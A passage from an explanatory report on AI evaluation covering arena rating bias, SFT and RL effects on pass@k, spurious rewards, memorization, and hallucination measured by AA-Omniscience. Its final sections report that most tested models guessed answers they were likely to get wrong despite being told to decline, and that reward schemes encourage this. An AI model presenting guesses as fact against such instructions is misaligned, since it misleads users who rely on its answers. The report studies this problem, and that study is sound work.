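Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger gain but gave inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the width of the bell curve from which they drew the variants' scores, and that this width determined the result. It also argued that the bias fades as new votes come in. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

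The unsigned *Feedback on Figure 7*, which criticises the simulation, distinguishes between picking a variant that voters really prefer and picking one that was lucky. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of equal general ability. How much voters really like each one varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each measured rating has a standard error of 6. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(100 + 36), or 11.7, and the highest will be about 23 points above the average. On average, 17 of those points reflect real preference and 6 are luck, so new votes will tend to reduce that variant's lead to about 17 points.

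Arena considers the lasting gain good because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair if "best" means the one that voters prefer. But the variants in this example have the same general ability, so the 17-point gain would not appear in benchmark scores. A trend line fitted to models from developers who each entered only one would underpredict the chosen variant's rating by 17 points, even though nobody had trained it differently from the others.

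Testing many variants also raises a question of fairness between developers. Arena initially answered that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison replied that this doesn't address the problem, because a company can still test dozens of models and release the one that scores highest while the other scores stay hidden. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for.

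Selection may have contributed to the experimental Maverick's rating, since Meta ran its private tests just before the Llama 4 release. But if Arena's estimate is about right, luck would account for only around ten points. The visible difference in style and LMArena's description of the model as customised suggest that training mattered more.

### Training on the arena's own data

To test the effect of training data, Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data, keeping the amount of training the same. They then compared the resulting models with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena questions. Another language model judged the answers.

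| Share of training data from the arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 200 rating points if human voters had produced those rates. MMLU accuracy declined slightly. One kind of training clearly moved one measure and not the other. Selection could not have caused this difference, because there was only one model for each mixture.

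Arena rightly objected that ArenaHard has no human votes, so the experiment does not show that a model's real rating would rise by a similar amount. Singh and colleagues relied on a correlation of 98.6% between ArenaHard and the arena, but that correlation is across models and doesn't show whether training that raises one model's ArenaHard score would also raise its arena rating. The training might have taught the model a style that the judging model rates higher than people do.

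### How well votes and benchmarks agree in 2026

Recent comparisons show weaker agreement than MixEval did. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined scores from 64 benchmarks into one capability scale. The scale's rank correlation was 0.70 with LMArena standings across 69 models and 0.93 with Epoch AI's capability index across 504 models. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports a similar contrast for 20 models, with Artificial Analysis's overall index correlating at 0.97 with GPQA Diamond but only 0.75 with LMArena ratings. By Kennaway's formula, two measures with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 put a pair of models in the same order about three times in four, compared with about nine times in ten for a correlation of 0.96.

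This doesn't prove that agreement has declined since 2024. Ni and colleagues built their benchmark to resemble users' questions, and most of the ordinary benchmarks they examined agreed much less with the arena. The later studies also cover different models. An individual model can still rank very differently on the two kinds of measure. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra came third on a benchmark of dialogue games but 91st on LMArena, according to *Language Equality has a Price* (2026).

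Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same NVIDIA base model into an assistant. They then tested the assistants on 20 benchmarks and in their own arena with blind human votes. Across the ten assistants, overall benchmark progress and human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, though with so few models the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.9. WildBench, on which a language model judges chat answers, had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ratings, while two sets of competition mathematics problems had correlations of 0.10 and −0.30.

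The assistant with the best score on one of those mathematics tests, AIME 2026, came eighth of ten with voters. Its agent had trained it on long chains of reasoning, which helped it solve hard problems. In the arena, however, it sometimes used up its allowance on reasoning that visitors could not see, and the arena had to prompt it for a final answer. Voters chose the longer answer 72% of the time. Controlling for style reduced the spread of the ten ratings from 365 points to 208 but did not bring them closer to the benchmarks (the correlation was 0.72). In this small sample, length and formatting had a large effect on the ratings but do not explain why the ratings disagreed with the benchmarks.

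In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own assistant and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten assistants improved relative to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings, but benchmark progress hardly changed, with a median gain of 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's version. The correlation between changes in benchmark progress and changes in human ratings was −0.19. Assistants with higher benchmark scores tended to get higher ratings from voters, but improving an assistant on one measure did not reliably improve it on the other.

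This is the difference between comparing models and changing one model, measured on the same ten assistants. It is still weak evidence that changes in benchmark scores and human ratings are unrelated. With only ten pairs of changes, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5, and the benchmark scores changed too little to show much of a relationship. One of the larger changes also had little to do with ability. An assistant lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read, yet its human rating rose by 68 points relative to NVIDIA's version.

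## Scores before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning RL usually comes late in training and uses a lot of computing power, so developers want to predict its result from scores they already have. Afterwards, they want to know whether a higher score means the model can solve a wider range of problems, and whether the same training would help other models. Researchers have found cases where each of these three inferences fails.

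### How the training works

A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, choosing its words partly at random so that the attempts differ, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group, and makes the words of above-average attempts more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable. The size of the change depends on the attempt's advantage:

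advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

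Pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct, measures how often such occasional successes occur. To estimate it for one problem, evaluators sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@1 is 20%. For pass@3, there are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain no correct one, so the result is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

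### Predicting the result from the score after fine-tuning

Before reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning, developers often train a model on worked solutions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Different teams may handle the two stages, and the SFT team usually tries to get the highest score it can at the end of its own stage. This makes sense if the model that scores best after SFT also ends up best after RL.

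Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested that assumption on hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They started from versions of Llama 3, Mistral NeMo and Qwen3 and fine-tuned many copies of each in different ways. They then gave all copies of the same starting model the same RL training and averaged each copy's accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

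Among the copies of Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score after SFT accounted for 43% of the variance in the score after RL, a correlation of about 0.66. By Kennaway's formula, the copy with the higher SFT score, of two copies, would also have the higher final score about 73% of the time. Knowing a copy's SFT score would narrow the prediction interval for its final score by only about 25%.

The relation was weaker still for Qwen3-4B. Fine-tuning on more examples substantially raised its score after SFT, but its score after RL stayed about the same. When Kang and colleagues repeated the same examples for more passes, the score after RL fell, even though the scores after SFT were well above the untrained model's. With Mistral, the score after SFT kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but the score after RL stopped improving after two.

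Short examples had a similar effect. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the shortest worked solutions, scores rose faster than with randomly chosen solutions, but the models did clearly worse after RL. The short solutions were easy to imitate because they resembled what the models already wrote. Kang and colleagues suggest that these solutions taught less of the harder reasoning that would have been useful in RL.

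Repetition probably hurts by making a model's attempts too similar. Suppose one copy of a model solves 40% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest, while another can solve 80% of the problems, but each on only 30% of attempts. The first has the higher pass@1, at 40% against 24%. But its attempts at any given problem would be all correct or all wrong, so RL would have nothing to reinforce. RL could in principle raise the second copy's pass@1 to 80%.

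In most of the experiments, two passes through half the examples gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL. Repetition did harm when it continued after the final score had stopped improving. SFT on the longest examples improved Qwen3's final result.

Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors. One was validation loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to worked solutions that it did not train on. A model that has learned its training examples too closely tends to have a high validation loss, and these models gained less from RL. The other predictor was pass@64. For each predictor, they repeatedly fitted a trend line to some of the copies and used it to predict the final scores of the others. With about half the copies in each group, the average share of variance that the predictions explained was:

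| What differed between copies | Starting model | Copies | Score after SFT | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of examples | Llama | 16 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Amount and repetition of examples | Mistral | 10 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Which examples | Llama | 17 | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Which examples | Mistral | 12 | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Validation loss has no figures in the last two rows because it isn't comparable between models that trained on different kinds of examples. Pass@64 did very well in those rows, but it requires at least 64 attempts at every problem. The figures for Mistral in the second row are very uncertain because each line was based on five models. Qwen3 has no row because its copies ended up too close together for a useful test. The better predictors therefore passed their test on the two starting models for which SFT had made a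 clear difference.

These correlations are across sibling models that differ only in SFT. Within such a family, a higher SFT score is moderately good evidence of a higher final score. But when a developer changes one recipe by adding more passes through the data, the SFT score can rise while the final score falls. Similarly, the relation across Kurz's typists did not hold when one person tried to type faster. A line fitted to one family also may not apply to another, since the same two stages of training improved Mistral's final results but left Qwen3's flat.

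### One attempt and many attempts

A model's score after RL can also serve as a proxy for how many problems it can solve. Most benchmarks report this score as accuracy in one attempt. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL, allowing many attempts at each problem. Their mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B.

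The RL-trained models scored higher at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark as *k* increased, usually when *k* was in the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version at *k* = 128. One RL-trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points at *k* = 1 but scored lower at large *k*.

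For example, suppose a benchmark has two problems. Before RL, a model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but its pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%. The model from before RL has the higher pass@k whenever *k* is at least 7. On any single problem, a model with a higher pass@1 also has a higher pass@k, but this isn't always true of averages over several problems.

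Yue and colleagues also followed one model during RL training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. Across models, pass@1 and pass@256 could still rise together, because a more capable model may have a better chance of success on nearly every problem. An evaluator who had seen that pattern could wrongly expect RL to raise both.

Six RL algorithms gave similar results, so the effect does not seem specific to one of them. The RL-trained models' less varied answers explain only part of it. When the researchers made an RL-trained model choose its words more randomly, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, instead raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@k at every *k* they tested.

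Yue and colleagues conclude that RL mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ways of reasoning. The base models also gave high probability to the solutions that the RL-trained models wrote, though this check used only two problems.

A lower pass@256 matters less to most users than a higher pass@1, because they ask a question once, and 256 attempts are of little use without a way to find the correct one. But the base model could be the better choice for someone who can check answers automatically, for example with software tests for programs or a proof checker for proofs.

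### Whether the training adds new solutions

One objection to pass@k is that it rewards lucky guesses. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999, a program that guessed at random would answer 12% of the problems correctly at least once in 128 attempts, and 64% in 1,024. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the written reasoning is also correct, and finds that RL can extend the range of problems a model solves by this measure. Where the base model still matches the RL-trained model, the paper suggests that the problems may be easy or that the model may have seen them in pretraining.

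This measure depends on another language model to check the reasoning. If that model accepted even 2% of flawed solutions, it would have an 87% chance of accepting at least one out of 100 such solutions. The paper reduces this risk by checking each solution several times.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading some of the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but they suggest that guessing doesn't explain the whole result. The base models also overtook the RL-trained models on programming benchmarks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

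Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) review ProRL, which trained for much longer, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model and with periodic resets. According to their review, ProRL reported solutions that could not be obtained just by sampling the base model, and the largest gains were on problems where the base model had struggled. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would eventually overtake the base model at large *k*. They used open models and fairly modest runs, so their results don't set a limit on what the largest developers can achieve with RL.

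Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Gemma's pass@1024 on the same task also rose, although its pass@1 fell.

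The change in pass@1024 also depended on the training data. Cheng and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen on the same mathematics problems plus 5,000 programming problems. On CodeContests, a programming benchmark, pass@1024 rose for one copy and fell for the other. So a rise in pass@1 isn't enough to predict whether pass@1024 will rise or fall.

A higher pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model has learned a new kind of solution either. If RL raises the chance of using a valid method from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1024 goes from about 10% to almost 100%, even though the base model already had the method. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower pass@k by changing how often a model chooses each of its existing strategies.

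They also compared Qwen's strategies on 240 questions, using 16 attempts per question before RL and 16 after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the attempts after RL used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the 16 attempts before RL. These strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the base model used 2% of the time would have a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

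Qwen and Gemma trained on the same problems and both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. An evaluator who measured only the gain in mathematics could not have predicted these changes. The two models also differed at the start, since only Gemma had been trained to follow instructions.

### Random rewards

Researchers often test a new training method on one model and hope it will work on others. Many chose Qwen2.5 because it was freely available and good at mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that this choice could be misleading. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with weaker or meaningless ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on the competition problems in MATH-500.

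| What earned a reward | Gain (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 | 63.2% |

To test rewards for wrong answers, the researchers kept only training problems where the model's most common answer was incorrect, then rewarded attempts that gave that answer. Those attempts may still have contained mostly correct reasoning. Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about the answer, but they produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

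Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Two published training methods that used very little information about correct answers also produced large gains on Qwen models and often none on the others.

Each gain is a change within one model, and Qwen and Llama differ in how they respond to the same change in training. A researcher who tested four Qwen models would find close agreement, but these models share much of their pretraining data, so they provide little evidence about Llama. Similarly, adding image classifiers trained on ImageNet gave no information about CLIP.

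### Why random rewards could help

Even before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an unusual habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65% of its answers to MATH-500. It couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers.

If accuracy with code and accuracy without code had each stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the gain from random rewards. The shift could account for more if code was especially helpful on the problems where the model switched to it.

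The researchers also tested the effect of code directly by making each model begin its answer with a sentence saying it would use Python. Without any training, this raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for which using code was a sign of a correct answer, from 49.4% to 64.4%. But it lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B, which is from the same developer as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 41.6% to 22.2%.

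Code was only one cause of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from any answer that contained Python, rewarding the format no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500. Training the model to avoid repeating itself also helped, so RL may have encouraged several useful behaviors.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping to explain how random rewards can encourage a habit, even though they should push it up as often as down. Clipping is a limit that GRPO places on how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but the limit never stops a word at 90% from rising, because 20% more would be above 100%. The limit still restricts how far that word can fall, so random rewards can gradually favour whatever the model already tends to do.

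When the researchers removed clipping, the model did not improve on average, though some runs improved by chance. This supports their explanation, but two of their three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to one-eighth, which could itself have reduced the gains.

### Starting scores and remembered problems

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven prominent papers on RL, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They found that most reported much lower scores for the models before RL than the developers or standardised tests had. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they preferred the 64.3% reported in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). With that starting score, the gain from random rewards would be 6.5 points instead of 21.4, and the gain from correct rewards 14.2 instead of 29.1.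 Rewarding the format would have lowered the score by about a point.

Those smaller gains are differences between scores from two different test setups. A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, the LessWrong forum version of the criticism, pointed out that the better setup might raise every score by 15 points, including those after RL. The critics agreed that it would be best to test all the models in the same way, but said they couldn't because, as far as they knew, the trained models had not been released. They still questioned whether RL had improved reasoning if different test settings could also raise accuracy.

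Shao and colleagues' results partly answer the commenter's question. They tried five prompts (the instructions that accompany each problem), and the model's score before RL ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The highest score came from meaningless Latin-like filler text. Three of the prompts gave starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2% but led to similar scores after RL, so among these three, a better prompt raised the score more before training than after. Changing the prompt alone could produce much of the gain that RL achieved with the default prompt.

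Some of the remaining gain may come from memorization. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama3.1-8B for 3.8%. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. On LiveMathBench, whose problems were released after the model, it completed none exactly. This is strong evidence that its pretraining text contained many of the MATH-500 problems. Memorization may also help explain Qwen2.5's tiny Oracle Performance Gap on MATH, although Llama's gap was small too.

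Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily. Random rewards made training unstable without reliable gains, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly made the model worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that the earlier gains came from recalling answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random and wrong rewards make the model recall answers instead of working them out.

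However, besides being new, long arithmetic expressions give a model less choice of method than competition problems do, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might not help with them. The 2025 AIME is a closer comparison, because its problems are also from a competition and are newer than the models. On that test, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This fits the memory explanation, but the test has only 30 problems, and they are much harder than those in MATH-500.

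Researchers have not settled how much each cause contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of studies on faulty rewards, describes a third view, that strong models can benefit from random rewards even without contamination. On this view, the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, which also appear in some models other than Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so their results are hard to compare.

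The contrast between model families is also less clear than it first seemed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that random rewards raised a version of OLMo-2 from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on mathematics problems it had not trained on. The training questions were strings of random text with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Leaving out that instruction gave a sharply different result, and the paper reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions of OLMo-2 also responded differently to identical training answers and random rewards. A model's family is therefore not enough to predict its response, which also depends on its version and the instructions used in training.

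## Factual accuracy and hallucination in reasoning models

A language model hallucinates when it presents something false as fact. One might expect a model that knows more to do this less, because it has fewer gaps to fill. If so, factual accuracy, which is easy to score, could serve as a proxy for how far people can trust a model's answers.

Evidence from before 2025 gave this expectation some support. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues that linked larger models with greater factual accuracy. When OpenAI (2025) released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, it also wrote that smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more.

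Part of this relation is arithmetic. A model gets each question right, gets it wrong or declines to answer, so the shares of these three outcomes add up to 100%. If every model answers every question, a model that is right 10 points more often must be wrong 10 points less often, and the correlation between the two shares is exactly −1. But this holds only while models decline about equally often. If training makes a model decline less often, its shares of right and wrong answers can both increase.

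### OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor

This happened with o3. OpenAI reported the results in the model's system card, a document on safety testing released with a model. PersonQA tests models on publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 varied questions with short answers. OpenAI compared the new models with o1, an earlier reasoning model. In the table, "right" and "wrong" are what OpenAI calls accuracy and hallucination rate. The last two columns are calculated from these, assuming both are shares of all questions.

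| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 83% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 100% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 99% |

As expected, the small model, o4-mini, was right less often than o1 and wrong more often. But o3 was right more often than o1 on PersonQA and also wrong twice as often. OpenAI attributes this to o3 making more claims overall, which leads to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. OpenAI described the effect as minor on SimpleQA and said more research was needed to find the cause.

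The figures agree with that account. On PersonQA, o3 answered 92% of the questions and o1 only 63%. Of the additional 29 points, 12 were right answers and 17 were wrong. That means about 41% of the extra answers were right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. A model with o1's knowledge might have produced o3's results just by guessing where o1 had declined, so the rise in accuracy from 47% to 59% is weak evidence that o3 knew more about people. On SimpleQA, o1 already answered 91% of the questions, which left little room for extra guesses. The share of questions answered correctly was 2 points higher for o3 than for o1, and the share answered wrongly was 7 points higher.

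All this depends on what the rates are shares of, which OpenAI did not state. It described both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if both rates were shares of attempted answers, they would add up to 100% for every model, and o1's add up to 63% on PersonQA. Shares of all questions fit better, because the two rates add up to no more than 100% in all six cases. Accuracy could also be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempted ones. In that case, o1 declined 44% of PersonQA questions and o3 declined 12%. Among the questions each model did not answer correctly, the share it got wrong instead of declining would then rise from 17% for o1 to 71% for o3, instead of from 30% to 80%. On either reading, o3 was much more willing to guess than o1.

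### Knowledge and willingness to guess

Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and for each of the other 60 it has a best guess with a 20% chance of being right. If it declines all 60, it gets 40 right and none wrong. If it guesses, it gets 52 right and 48 wrong on average. Guessing raises its accuracy by 12 points, although it has learned nothing. If training instead taught it the answers to 12 more questions and it still declined the rest, its accuracy would also be 52%, but with no wrong answers. An evaluator who looks only at accuracy can't tell these two models apart.

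Knowing more and guessing more both raise a model's accuracy, but knowing more lowers its hallucination rate while guessing more raises it. Guessing therefore plays the same role as the misleading clue did for image classifiers. Among models that know about the same amount, the more accurate ones will tend to guess more.

Whether guessing pays depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *w* points. A guess with probability *q* of being right then earns *q* − *w*(1 − *q*) on average, which is better than declining only if

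*q* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

Most benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. If a wrong answer loses one point, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If it loses half a point, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above one in three.

Jackson and colleagues cite *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, which traces persistent hallucination to scoring that rewards guessing over declining to answer. Most benchmarks score this way, which reinforces overconfidence in the later stages of training. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) points out that a developer whose model is judged only on correct answers also has a reason to make it attempt every question.

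The usual reward in reasoning RL has the same weakness, since it doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one is right, six are wrong, and in one the model admits that it has no answer. GRPO's formula gives the admission and the wrong answers the same advantage, −0.38, so training discourages them equally. If each wrong answer lost a point, the admission would have an advantage of +0.90, and training would make such admissions more likely.

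This is a plausible reason for reasoning RL to increase guessing, but the rewards mostly concern mathematics and code, where an attempt that might fail is often worth making. The habit of guessing would have to carry over to questions about people, dates or laws to raise the hallucination rate on PersonQA.

### A test that counts declining separately

Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis designed AA-Omniscience to measure knowledge and guessing separately. The original version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and removed those that were too easy or ambiguous. One question requires the heating value of a particular kind of coke to one decimal place. Models answer without web search or other tools, and are told that it is better to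 admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer.

A separate model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the numbers of these are *c*, *p*, *i* and *a*, the three measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

This hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly, so it corresponds to the last column of the table for o3 rather than to the 16% and 33% that OpenAI reported. The comparable figure for o3 on PersonQA is about 80%. Comparing its reported 33% with another model's 50% on AA-Omniscience would therefore be misleading, because it would make o3 look like the more cautious model. Even the 80% and 50% are not fully comparable, because the two tests use different questions.

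Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models. GPT-5 and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 81% and 64%, respectively. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, and a hallucination rate of 48%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

Only three of the 36 models had an Omniscience Index above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Because the index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, a model that answered only the questions it was more likely to get right than wrong should score above zero. So nearly all the models were answering questions they were likely to get wrong, despite the instruction not to.

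Among open-weight models, those with more parameters tended to be more accurate, as the earlier work on size would suggest, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had a higher Omniscience Index than some larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%, according to Artificial Analysis. General capability also predicted hallucination poorly. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the company's overall Intelligence Index but hallucinated too often to do well on the Omniscience Index.

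The results also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science and sixteenth overall. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, which could favour models from the same family. Any such bias should have helped GPT-5, so it would not easily explain the model's high hallucination rate.

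A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model's answers are reliable. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% of the test correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining questions, which is 22% of the whole test. Ignoring partially correct answers, 42% of its answers were right. GPT-5 was right on 39% of the test and wrong on 49%, so 44% of its answers were right. Haiku gave fewer than half as many answers as GPT-5, but someone reading a single answer would have had about the same chance of being misled by either model.

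In September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model without reasoning. A model with a rate this low almost never gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, but it can achieve that by declining nearly every question. Like accuracy, the hallucination rate is therefore inadequate by itself.

### Results from October and November 2026

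Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October 2026, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Models average about 2 points lower than on the original version on the Omniscience Index, now called the net score, so results from the two versions are close but not interchangeable. The company also released a new public sample of questions. Across 86 models, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on public and private questions, so scores depend little on which of these questions a model gets.

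The four models below are recent reasoning models tested at high or maximum effort. The hallucination rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the rates for the other three come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
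| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | second only to Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | about 59% | 60 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | at most about 49% | 50 |

The accuracy figures in the table are calculated from net scores. If *h* is the hallucination rate as a fraction and S the net score, then S = accuracy − *h* × (100 − accuracy), which rearranges to

accuracy = (S + 100*h*) / (1 + *h*)

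Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which gives an accuracy of (48 + 50)/1.5, or about 65%. This agrees with the 66% Artificial Analysis lists for the model at a slightly lower effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, which gives an accuracy of 59%. The third-best score was 46, and Gemini 4 Argon wasn't in the top three, so its accuracy can't have been much above 49%.

In this group, the more accurate a model was, the more it hallucinated, which is the opposite of what was originally expected. Four leading models are far too few to establish a rule, but they show that the more accurate of two top models can also hallucinate much more. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about 6 percentage points more often than Gemini 4 Carbon, but roughly 21% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's, again ignoring partially correct answers.

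Guessing could account for the whole 6 points. Carbon gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37% of the questions. If it had guessed on all of them and been right one time in five, its accuracy would have risen by 7 points, to about 66%.

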